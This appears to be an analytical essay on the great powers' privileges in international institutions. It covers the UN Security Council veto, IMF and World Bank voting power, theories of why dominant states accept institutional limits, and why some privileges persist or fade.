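Frustration with the talks has revived interest in a review conference. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed, though Ryan does not report that she asked for a conference. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia have endorsed the use of Article 109 and that Romania has called for it. He also notes that 148 countries asked for UN reform at the Assembly in 2025, a much vaguer request. By these counts, six governments have clearly asked for a conference, which needs 129 votes.

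Advocates of a conference under Article 109 stress that no permanent member can veto it and that each state would have one vote. But any change the conference adopts needs the same ratifications as an amendment under Article 108, so a permanent member can still block the change. Ryan concedes this and replies that ordinary amendments face the same veto "one proposal at a time". In his view, the case for a conference has to rest on what it could do without ratification.

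A conference to review the UN Charter would oblige the permanent members to answer the rest of the membership in public, on a document that more than 140 of today's members had no part in founding. It could also agree on how to read the existing text, such as the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain, which the Security Council has rarely enforced. If a large majority insisted on that rule, a permanent member that voted in its own case would at least have to defend doing so. Changes in practice have worked before. The Council came to accept that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, but the permanent members went along with that willingly. They have much less reason to accept a reading that takes a vote away from them.

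Some governments worry that a conference would let others weaken the Charter's commitments on human rights and gender equality. In CIVICUS Lens' *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), Heba Aly, who directs the Article 109 Coalition, answers that attempts to roll back such norms in the Assembly have failed to win the two-thirds majority an amendment would need. Ryan agrees that a harmful amendment would be hard to pass, but notes that the threshold would not stop a conference from adopting a regressive declaration. Because declarations need no ratification, a conference could use them for good or harm without the agreement of the five permanent members.

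China's opposition to "any attempt to launch an alternative platform" for Council reform would presumably extend to a conference, and the Soviet Union voted against one in 1955, but neither can prevent the other members from meeting. The campaign first has to win two thirds of the Assembly by bringing together the Group of Four, the African Group and enough of their rivals. These governments have failed to agree on a text since 2009. The vote to call a conference would be easier to win because they could leave open who gets a seat, but they would have to settle that before the conference could adopt an enlargement.

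## What have the privileges been worth to those who hold them?

Permanent members have mainly used the veto to stop the Security Council from acting against themselves and their allies. In the IMF and the World Bank, American influence affects which countries get loans and how strict the conditions are. It is much harder to tell how much of that influence comes from American votes and how much from the size of the United States.

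### Who has vetoed what

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. Vetoes outnumber proposals because several members can veto the same proposal.

| Member | All vetoes | On admitting states to the UN | On peace and security | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 51 | 105 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 87 | 27 |
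| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China each cast one more veto in September 2026, and Russia cast another in October, bringing Russia's total to at least 158 and China's to at least 23. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (2026) gives higher figures for August, 162 for Russia and 95 for the United States, probably because it counts vetoes differently.

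About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes kept states out of the UN. Sievers and Daws (2025) explain in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that the Soviet Union thought Western states were unfairly excluding socialist countries, and that it vetoed some applicants several times. They therefore count these vetoes separately when measuring how often a member has blocked action on peace and security.

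The United States cast no vetoes until March 1970. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the non-profit Security Council Report, notes that the General Assembly leaned towards the West until the mid-1960s and that decolonisation then changed its composition. A member that usually wins the vote does not need its veto, so it can have a great deal of influence while casting few vetoes.

Since 2000, Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria, and China joined it on ten. China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. According to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's own list, the United States vetoed 21 drafts between 2000 and September 2025. Eighteen concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and another would have recommended Palestine for UN membership. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking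 a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

### What the veto has protected

Four of the five permanent members have used the veto to shield their own military operations. Britain and France vetoed two drafts on the Suez crisis the day before they began bombing Egypt. The Soviet Union vetoed drafts on its interventions in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, the United States did so over Grenada and Panama, and Russia did so over Ukraine.

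The veto has also protected trading partners. France, Britain and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. They did allow the Council to impose an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977.

In practice the veto covers more than the Charter allows. Council members have often ignored the duty to abstain in their own disputes, and Security Council Report cites a scholar who found 16 such cases between 1952 and 1990. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member mentioned the rule when explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have been protecting their own right to vote in future disputes.

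A veto has the same result as the Council doing nothing, which does not always suit the state that casts it. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there the following April. Russia wanted to extend the mission for another year, but its own draft got only three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. The mission's mandate therefore ran out the next day (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*), months earlier than the American draft had proposed.

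Negotiators can design an agreement so that a veto brings sanctions back instead of blocking them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in 2025. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions, although eleven members voted in favour. The sanctions stayed in force (Lederer 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

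### Drafts that never reached a vote

The statistics leave out drafts that sponsors dropped or weakened because they expected a veto. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report says that veto threats have prevented meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, among other places. Nobody has a reliable count of these cases, because a draft usually leaves a written record only if its sponsors circulate it as a Council document, and they seldom do that unless they expect it to pass. Security Council Report proposes that an independent institute regularly interview Council members about who made a threat, how, and against what text, but acknowledges that the accounts would sometimes conflict.

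In April 2026, an early draft of a UN resolution on the Strait of Hormuz would have allowed military action to keep the strait open. After Russia, China and France objected, the sponsors removed all references to offensive action, according to The Journal's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*. Eleven members voted for the weaker text, but Russia and China vetoed it, as UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported. France had helped to change the draft without casting a veto, so its long record of not using the veto does not mean that the privilege is worthless to it.

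Some vetoes block drafts that would have achieved little even if adopted. Sievers and Daws observe that Council members have become less willing to hide their divisions since 2000. Some sponsors now put doomed drafts like these to the vote to make an opponent veto them in public.

### What it costs to use a veto

The harm a state suffers from casting a veto is mostly to its reputation. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate each veto, and the debate on the Hormuz vetoes was the 21st meeting under that rule, according to the United Nations transcript. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes another such debate on 1 October. Every permanent member that has cast a veto since 2022 has spoken in these debates, although the rule does not require it to.

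The debates have not made vetoes rarer. In 2024 permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, the most in any year since 1986. In October 2026 Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, objected to calling the veto a defect and described it as a founding guarantee against new global threats, according to *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

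Vetoes can also damage relations with another great power. When the United States proposed another resolution on Hormuz in May 2026, L'Orient Today's *US-proposed Iran resolution at UN faces likely vetoes from China, Russia* reported that a Chinese veto would be awkward just before President Trump's visit to Beijing, though diplomats still thought one likely.

Britain and France probably have more to lose from casting a veto than the other permanent members, since many governments already question their permanent seats. The veto is also worth less when other members can act without the Council. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without asking the Council to authorise it, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto.

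### How much power a share of the votes gives

In the IMF, a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often its vote decides the result. Voting-power indices measure this directly. The Banzhaf index, one of the most common, counts how often a member's vote would be decisive across all the ways the other members could vote.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a motion needs more than half. If B and C both vote no, the motion fails whatever A does. In the other three combinations of their votes, A's vote decides. B decides only when A votes yes and C votes no, and C decides only when A votes yes and B votes no.

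| Member | Votes | Cases it decides, simple majority | Cases it decides, 85% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 30 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 20 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Under a simple majority, A has half the votes but three fifths of the power, because it accounts for three of the five cases in which a member's vote is decisive. B has 50 percent more votes than C but the same power. If the threshold rises to 85 percent, a motion needs all three members, so B and C gain the veto that A already had, and all three have equal power.

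In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Dennis Leech (2002) applied a voting power index to the Fund's 1999 vote shares. The United States had about 17 percent of the votes but a considerably larger share of the power over ordinary decisions. Its power was much more limited on decisions that need a special majority. It could always block these proposals but had little chance of getting one through, because almost any large group of other members could block them too. Leech concluded that such high thresholds severely reduce the Fund's ability to act.

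A rough calculation with recent vote shares gives a similar result. If every other member voted by coin toss, the United States would decide about three quarters of simple-majority ballots. It would have nearly a quarter of the total power with 16.5 percent of the votes. This is because the remaining votes are spread among 190 members and would tend to cancel out.

The index assumes that governments vote at random, which they do not. Euro-area countries together have more votes than the United States, and if they always voted as a bloc, American power would fall. The Fund's Executive Board also rarely takes formal votes. Its chair normally judges the sense of the meeting, and directors know roughly how a vote would go. The index therefore describes what the rules make possible, and researchers have to look at the loans themselves to see what happens in practice.

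### Loans to friendly governments

In Intelsat, American control brought visible benefits, such as contracts for American firms. In the Fund, researchers have to infer American influence by comparing how the Fund treats similar borrowers. Strom Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, studied 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994. He used economic indicators to estimate each country's chance of getting a loan, then added how often it voted with the United States on UN questions that mattered to Washington. Countries that moved towards the American position were more likely to get a loan, but he found less consistent evidence that long-standing agreement helped. This may be because a government that wants to win new friends has little reason to spend money on those it already has.

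A country's UN votes may depend on its hopes of a loan, so Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland measured political importance by temporary membership of the Security Council instead. Regional groups often decide which state serves by taking turns. A state's vote is valuable to the United States while it is on the Council but loses that value soon after it leaves.

*Global Horse Trading* (2009) used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to be in an IMF programme, even after allowing for economic conditions and lasting differences between countries. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same authors, examined up to 314 programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members received conditions about 30 percent softer. Their companion study of the World Bank found that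 temporary members got more projects but not larger loans.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that a country's American aid rises by 59 percent and its UN aid by 8 percent while it holds an elected seat on the Council. The increases are greater in years with major diplomatic events and mostly disappear when the term ends. These findings suggest that the veto has limited value, since even a permanent member has reason to court elected members when it wants a resolution to pass.

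The United States can influence World Bank lending without asking for anything. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan (2021) compared the conditions attached to World Bank loans and found that borrowers that voted with the United States at the UN had to carry out fewer reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. They found no evidence that these borrowers had traded their votes for American help. They think that Bank staff, knowingly or not, design programmes that the United States will accept. Counting only interventions would therefore miss much of American influence.

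Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) puts more weight on intervention but treats it as exceptional. Stone argues that the Fund normally follows its own procedures, but the United States goes around them when it has a vital interest in a borrower. During the Mexican crisis of 1995, the United States pressed the Fund to approve $17.8 billion, almost seven times Mexico's quota, and several European directors abstained in protest. His statistical work supports this argument, since countries important to the United States got narrower conditions mainly when they were financially vulnerable.

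Sturm, Helge Berger and Jakob de Haan (2005) were more sceptical in *Which Variables Explain Decisions on IMF Credit?* They used data on 118 countries from 1971 to 2000 and re-estimated their model with many combinations of explanatory factors to see which ones held up. Those that did were mostly economic. Most of the political factors from earlier studies did not hold up, and those that did had more to do with whether a country signed an agreement than with how much money it received. They did not test Security Council membership, for which the evidence is stronger than for UN voting.

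### What UN votes cannot show

A correlation between UN votes and loans can have several causes. A government may vote with the United States because it wants a loan, or because it has already received one. A new government may open its economy, move closer to the United States and ask the Fund for help at the same time, in which case its politics would explain both the votes and the loan. Agreement in the General Assembly can also rise or fall because the subjects of the votes change from year to year, even if no government changes its mind. And most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government may give up very little by voting with the United States.

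Studies of temporary Council members avoid most of these problems, but they still do not isolate the value of voting rights. The United States would be an important member of the Fund even with 10 percent of the votes, because it has the largest economy and issues the main reserve currency. To measure what its formal privilege adds, researchers would have to observe the same country with and without that privilege.

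The closest available evidence comes from comparing institutions. Daniel Yew Mao Lim and Vreeland (2013), in *Regional Organizations and International Politics*, followed 24 of the Asian Development Bank's borrowers from 1968 to 2009. Japan is the bank's joint largest shareholder with the United States and has always supplied its president. Asian countries received over 30 percent more in loans on average while they were on the Security Council, particularly after 1985, when Japan became more assertive abroad. Japan thus seems to have gained influence over the Security Council, where it has no permanent seat, through its leading position in the bank. But Japan was also one of the bank's main funders, so its votes may not have been decisive.

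Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest that a state can influence an institution's aid without weighted votes. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, accounts for most of the increase in UN aid that they found, and each state on its board has one vote. The United States was its largest government donor, and an American headed it throughout the period they studied.

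## Why would a dominant state accept limits on itself, and why do its rules persist?

The United States could influence UNICEF with a single vote on its board, and after 1945 it could have lent money or sent troops without asking anyone. Yet it founded institutions whose rules limited it as well as other states. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a war gives up some freedom of action in return for an order that should still favour it after it declines.

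### The winner's bargain

A great war can leave one state with far more power than the rest, an advantage Ikenberry compares to a windfall. The winner can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. A state that dominates has to win every dispute afresh and will win fewer as it weakens, whereas rules that suit it can go on working in its favour.

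The weaker states have to agree, but they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. If they expect it to decline, they may prefer to wait for a better deal. The winner therefore offers to use its power through agreed rules and procedures, and in return the others commit themselves while it is still strong. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use their victory to rule forever.

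Ikenberry argues that such a bargain requires a large gap in power, so that the winner can give up short-term gains and the other states are eager for reassurance. It also helps if the states are democracies, because foreign governments can see how a democracy makes its decisions and can lobby it, and he thinks its commitments are harder to undo.

Britain led Europe after 1815, but Russia's policy depended on the whims of Tsar Alexander, and a proposed general guarantee of security failed. In 1919 more of the powers were democracies, and Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure mainly on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and missed opportunities. By 1945 the United States was further ahead of the other powers than the leading state had been in 1815 or 1919, and European governments wanted to bind it with commitments. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation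 of the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and several alliances in Asia.

Ikenberry's main evidence that the bargain worked comes from after the Cold War. While the Soviet threat lasted, the industrial democracies had another reason to cooperate. Several realists, who explain international politics chiefly by the distribution of power, expected NATO to weaken and old rivalries to return once that threat had gone. A decade later, neither had happened. But Ikenberry also cites a realist explanation, that the United States was so far ahead that opposing it would have been hopeless. A single decade could not settle which explanation was right. Randall Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of restraint by victorious powers but doubts that institutions were what restrained them.

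### Why staying gets cheaper

The winner benefits from the bargain only if the rules outlast its lead. To explain how they can, Ikenberry uses the economic idea of increasing returns, which is that some choices become more attractive as more people make them.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first drivers choose at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, because driving against the traffic is dangerous. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

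Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, one of which prefers A and the other B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose buyers who prefer B value it at 20 points more than A, and each adopter adds one point to a technology's value. These buyers will still choose A once it has over 20 more adopters than B. From then on every buyer chooses A, its lead grows, and a small subsidy for B changes nothing. A chance run of early buyers who prefer A can decide the outcome.

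Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) applies the idea of increasing returns to political institutions. Pierson uses "path dependence" to mean a process in which each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back. Arthur had identified four sources of increasing returns, and each has a counterpart in the institutions founded after 1945.

| Source | In technology | In an international institution |
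|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | A factory is expensive to build, so its owner keeps using it | Dozens of parliaments would have to ratify a replacement treaty |
| Learning | Users get better with practice | Diplomats and staff know the procedures and precedents |
| Coordination | A product is worth more when others use it too | A Security Council decision matters because nearly every state has promised to carry it out |
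| Adaptive expectations | People back the product they expect to win | Governments put little effort into a reform they expect to fail |

Early events matter most in such a process. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls always settles, but at a level that differs each time the urn is filled and depends largely on the first few draws. In 1944 Roosevelt could propose to three other governments that Brazil get a permanent Security Council seat, whereas today Brazil would need an amendment to the Charter to get one.

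Pierson thinks arrangements are more likely to persist in politics than in the economy. A firm with a bad product loses its customers to a rival, but few institutions have rivals. Politicians who take on the burden of a change have often left office before the benefits arrive. People who design institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, to constrain their opponents or to make their own promises believable. Those who hold authority can use it to get more, as the United States did when IMF members raised the threshold for amendments just as its share of the votes became too small to block them under the old one.

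The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a bad choice should not last if people know of a better one, because somebody could profit by organising the switch. An investor can buy into a promising technology early and wait. Pierson answers that nobody can patent or buy shares in a better international institution.

Increasing returns explain why states don't leave the United Nations, but not why five of its members have a veto. The other members could keep the organisation and change only the voting rule, except that the amendment clause lets the five block that change. Leaving would be the strongest threat against them, but it would mean giving up everything the other members have invested in the organisation.

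### A worse rule that survives

Suppose ten states belong to an institution that one of them founded. Under the present rules, an ordinary member gains 10 points for every state that takes part, including itself, for a total of 100. The founder's privileges give it 15 points per state, or 150. Under fairer rules, every member would gain 12 points per state, or 120 if all ten adopted them. Each state would lose 10 points in moving to a new institution with those rules.

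| States that move | Points for each mover, after the cost of moving | Points for each ordinary member that stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| One ordinary member | 2 | 90 |
| Five ordinary members | 50 | 50 |
| Six ordinary members | 62 | 40 |
| All nine ordinary members | 98 | – |
| All ten states | 110 | – |

The fairer rules would raise the group's total from 1,050 points to 1,100, even after subtracting the points members lose by moving. But a member that moves alone drops from 100 points to 2. An ordinary member does better by moving only if it expects at least five others to move. If five others move, it would get 62 points by moving and 50 by staying. If four do, it would get 50 by moving and 60 by staying.

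The privilege depends on this lack of confidence. If all nine ordinary members left, the founder would have only 15 points and would do better to follow them, which would bring everyone to 110. But if the founder counted for as much as five ordinary members, as a large economy might, the others would have 140 points under the old rules. If all nine left, they would drop to 98 and have to hope that the founder followed.

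The ordinary members could also offer to compensate the founder for changing the rules. The founder would lose 40 points from the change, and the other nine would gain 90 between them. If each of the nine gave the founder 5 points, it would end up with 155 and they would have 105 between them, so everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can always reach bargains like this if contracts are enforceable, everyone has full information and there are no transaction costs. Robert Keohane points out in *After Hegemony* that none of these conditions holds between states. The founder would have to give up its privileges first and then trust nine governments to keep compensating it.

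### Cheaper to keep than to create

Keohane published his book in 1984, when American economic dominance had visibly declined and many scholars expected the institutions the United States had founded to decline with it. He argued that they could survive because they are useful to their members. They give governments a regular place to negotiate and reliable information about one another, and they let officials trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

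Such an institution is hard to create because governments have to negotiate it without the information and trust that it will later provide. Keohane borrows a model from Oliver Williamson in which a small group of large firms can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation. Moving the group from low to high takes much better conditions than keeping it there. In the same way, a dominant power may be necessary to found an institution but not to maintain it.

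Members may therefore keep an institution even when all of them would prefer somewhat different rules. A government also has reasons to obey a rule it dislikes. If it breaks its trade commitments to protect its makers of nuts and bolts, other governments may close their markets to its semiconductors, and fewer may trust its next promise.

The theory explains well why the IMF outlived American dominance, but it does not imply that the IMF's rules are fair. Keohane warns that states can use institutions for narrow interests as well as shared ones. A member will put up with the American veto if it is better off inside the Fund than outside, so its continued membership does not show that the veto benefits it.

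### Joining because the alternative is worse

In *Ruling the World*, Lloyd Gruber (2000) questions whether a state's decision to join an arrangement is evidence that it benefits. He argues that some states can go ahead whether or not the others take part, and that doing so removes the status quo the others would have preferred. He calls this go-it-alone power.

Suppose three countries each have 50 points without a trade agreement. Two of them sign one, which raises each of them to 60 but takes business away from the third, which drops to 30. If joining would give the third country 40 points, it will ask to join. Its choice is rational and nobody has threatened it, but it ends up with 10 points fewer than it had before the agreement.

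Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Gruber (1999), *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into NAFTA, which they intensely disliked, and that they joined so as not to be left behind. Mexico asked for the negotiations in 1990, which fits badly with intense dislike. But the United States and Canada had already signed their own trade agreement in 1988, so Mexico could no longer keep things as they had been.

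The small states at San Francisco fit Gruber's argument. They gave up the veto that each had held in the League, knowing that the great powers could go ahead without them, so their vote for the great powers' veto is weak evidence that they gained from it. They may still have gained from the Charter as a whole, because the League had failed to protect its members and a veto there was worth little.

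Ikenberry and Gruber both argue that weaker states compare membership with what the strong state would otherwise do. Ikenberry thinks the strong state also gives something up, a claim that can be checked against the rules.

### The exemptions

The privileges freed their holders from rules that bound everyone else. The table sets each exemption beside the limits that the founders did accept.

| Institution | What the other members accepted | The founders' exemption | What the founders accepted |
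|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | They must carry out the Council's decisions, including sanctions against themselves | Each permanent member can veto any such decision | Another permanent member can stop them from using the Council |
| IMF | Amendments that win enough votes bind them | The United States can block any amendment | A simple majority can outvote them on loans |
| NPT | They may not have nuclear weapons and must admit inspectors | The five keep their weapons and need not accept inspections | They may not pass on the weapons and must negotiate on disarmament |
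| Intelsat, 1964 | They could not outvote the United States | The United States had a majority, and its company ran the system | The United States needed some other members' votes on important decisions, and had to attend a conference on new rules |

The founders mostly accepted limits on what they could make the institution do, and far fewer on what they could do themselves. A permanent member cannot order sanctions against another's ally, but the Council cannot stop it from going to war. Ikenberry concedes part of this, writing that the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", but adds that the institutions inevitably limited it to some extent.

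One can defend his theory by arguing that the exemptions made the bargain possible. Weaker states feared both abandonment and domination. The veto eased the fear of abandonment by making membership safe for the United States, which had stayed out of the League, but it did much less to ease the fear of domination. His theory is about democracies, so it is also hard to apply to the Security Council, where two of the five permanent members were the Soviet Union and China.

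The IMF is a fairer test, because the Soviet Union stayed out and most of the Fund's leading members were democracies. The United States did take on duties there, promising to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. It also accepted the "scarce currency clause", which let members restrict imports from a country whose currency the Fund was running out of. In 1944 that could only have meant the United States, which sold far more abroad than it bought. The Fund never used the clause. The gold promise did limit American policy for some years, as Keohane notes, until the United States broke it on 15 August 1971 without consulting the other members.

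Sceptics see such episodes as evidence that strong states bind themselves only when they give up little by doing so. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, wrote that when the national interest conflicts with an international agency, the national interest wins. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, extended the argument to institutions in general. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states would spend so much on institutions if institutions made no difference. Mearsheimer's answer, that American policymakers were ideologically blind to realism, did not convince them.

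The gold promise supports a middle position, that the limits were real as long as the burden of accepting them was moderate. The government kept the promise for years even though it was inconvenient, which suggests it had some intention of accepting limits. But it was not firmly bound, since it dropped the promise in an evening.

Domestic politics gives states another reason to bind themselves. *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance* (Gruber 1999) argues that governments also sign international agreements to protect their policies from opponents at home who may later take power. Pierson makes a similar point about designers who tie their successors' hands. This strategy works only if the successors find it hard to leave the agreement.

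### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

American membership of many bodies proved easy to end. On 4 February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation and treaty to which the United States belonged. On 7 January 2026 he directed federal agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, all listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Thirty-one are UN entities, including the climate convention, the Population Fund and the Peacebuilding Commission. The other 35 include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which the three NAFTA countries set up alongside their trade agreement.

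According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the United States withdrew because these bodies no longer served American interests. Its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) was separate and was due to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. In September the United States left a European anti-corruption group (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). In November it was about to become the first country to skip its regular review at the UN Human Rights Council (ABC News, *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review*, 2026).

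The list of 66 does not include the Security Council, the IMF, the World Bank, the IAEA or the NPT. The United States kept its place wherever it holds one of the privileges described here, although the president's review was still under way in January. This fits the sceptics' view that a strong state stays where membership restricts it little. But these institutions also deal with war, money and nuclear weapons, and the United States might have stayed in them without any privilege. It did leave the WHO, which is large and important but gives it no special vote. That one case cannot show that privilege made the difference, particularly since the administration had other quarrels with the WHO.

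The withdrawals count against Ikenberry's expectation that democracies' commitments would be more durable than those of other states, since an election and a presidential memorandum were enough to undo dozens of them. Alex Roland (2003), reviewing *After Victory*, had noted Ikenberry's apparent optimism that the United States had found a workable formula for a stable order. Ikenberry did warn that the United States would underestimate the drawbacks of acting alone, and that the states whose power lasts longest work through institutions. Keohane would look for the harm in the terms that other governments demand the next time Washington wants an agreement. Either kind of harm could take more than two years to appear.

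Increasing returns help explain why the exits were selective. A study group on lead and zinc gives its largest members little they could not get by other means, so they lose little by leaving. After Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, the former American diplomat Esther Brimmer concluded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) that the United States did not seem ready to leave the UN altogether. At the end of October, the United States was still putting its own drafts to the Security Council.

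A state with a privilege also has more to lose by leaving. When the United States left the WHO, it gave up one vote among more than 190. If it left the Security Council, it would lose the power to block action against itself or its allies. The Soviet Union could not use that power while it boycotted the Council in 1950.

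## Why did some privileges fade while others lasted?

Increasing returns make every established institution harder to leave, but the difficulty varies widely by field. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Phillip Lipscy (2017) uses this variation to explain why some institutions redistribute influence as power shifts and others hardly do.

Lipscy, a political scientist, draws on the economics of competition to argue that an institution with many rivals has to keep its members satisfied, as a firm does its customers. Governments, private donors and regional banks can all give development aid, so a member that feels underrepresented in one aid body can credibly threaten to send its money elsewhere. Fewer institutions can rescue whole countries from financial crises, because that takes large sums at short notice, sensitive information about many economies, and a membership broad enough to make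 unpopular conditions acceptable. In the Stanford News Service interview *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy said this locks dissatisfied states into the IMF "even if they believe the institution is fundamentally unfair".

An institution with rivals must adjust its privileges or lose members, and only one without serious rivals can stay both unequal and important. For example, Brazil left the League of Nations for good after the League offered Germany a permanent Council seat in 1926 but offered Brazil and Spain only "semi-permanent" seats, which depended on election.

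Strong states also threaten to leave. The United States paid the largest share of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, but had one vote, like every other member. When the other members refused to change the voting rules, it left in the mid-1980s and stayed away for nearly twenty years. According to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999, so the agency was slow to adjust even after losing its largest contributor. The United States had more success in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, where it won better voting rules by threatening to withdraw its money.

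### Measuring the lag

Lipscy's simplest measure divides a country's share of IMF votes by its share of world output. He found that the vote shares of Germany, Italy and Japan lagged behind their output shares for more than half a century after their defeat, and he calls this the "World War II effect". The effect also appears in staffing. In 2012 France had 337 high-ranking officers in international organisations, Germany had 260, and Japan had 49, fewer than Australia. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China and Russia together paid less than 5 percent.

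Calculated from IMF votes in December 2025 and output at market exchange rates, the measure is about 0.35 for China and over 1.5 for Japan. Japan has gone from too few votes for its output to too many, because its share of world output has shrunk faster than its share of the votes. When an institution is slow to adjust votes, a country's voting share lags behind both its rise and its decline. The World War II effect is therefore probably due as much to the defeated countries' rapid recovery as to the side they fought on.

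*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Clark, which found that military alliances and social networks, as well as GDP, affected votes in the Fund and the Bank from 1951 to 2010.

### The Fund and the Bank compared

The main test of Lipscy's theory compares the IMF with the World Bank. His article *Explaining Institutional Change* treats them as having identical members and internal rules but working in different fields. The IMF's field is hard for competitors to enter, while the Bank's is crowded. If he is right, voting shares should shift faster in the Bank, and they did for Japan. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF votes. In the early 1980s it threatened to withhold contributions unless its position improved, and the Bank's members gave way years earlier than the Fund's.

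| | IMF | World Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Japan reached second place | Around 1990 | Mid-1980s |
| China passed Germany, France and Britain | 2016 | 2010 |
| China's share | 6.08% of votes (2025) | 6.01% of shares (agreed in 2018) |
| US share of votes at the start | About 32% | About a third |
| US share of votes recently | 16.49% | 16.05% |

The voting rules of the IMF and the World Bank differ slightly, however. Changing quotas in the IMF takes 85 percent of the votes, but raising capital in the World Bank takes only 75 percent. In the 1980s the United States held roughly a fifth of the votes in both, so it could block an increase in Japan's share by itself in the IMF but not in the World Bank. This difference would have favoured Japan in the World Bank even without competition from other lenders.

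In 2010, governments agreed to raise China's voting share in both the World Bank and the IMF, but the IMF increase took effect only after the US Congress approved it five years later. China's share is now almost the same in both institutions, and so is the American share. Competition between lenders may have affected how quickly votes shifted, but it has made little difference to how they are now distributed.

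Votes in the Bank do not track economic weight closely either. According to the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors both institutions, China, India, Britain and the United States have fewer votes than the Bank's own formula would give them, while Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have more (*The World Bank shareholding review*, 2025).

### Six privileges side by side

The founding powers' shares of votes or seats have often fallen, but their vetoes and legal status have mostly lasted, as the last column of the table shows.

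| Institution | Form of privilege | Scheduled renegotiation | Who could block change | Outside options | Years until the founders' share fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Named seats and a veto | A vote in 1955 on whether to hold a review | Each permanent member | Acting alone or with allies | 20 for seats; no change to the veto in 81 |
| IMF | Votes by quota, with a high threshold | Quota review every five years | United States | Own reserves and regional funds | Under 25 for votes; veto kept |
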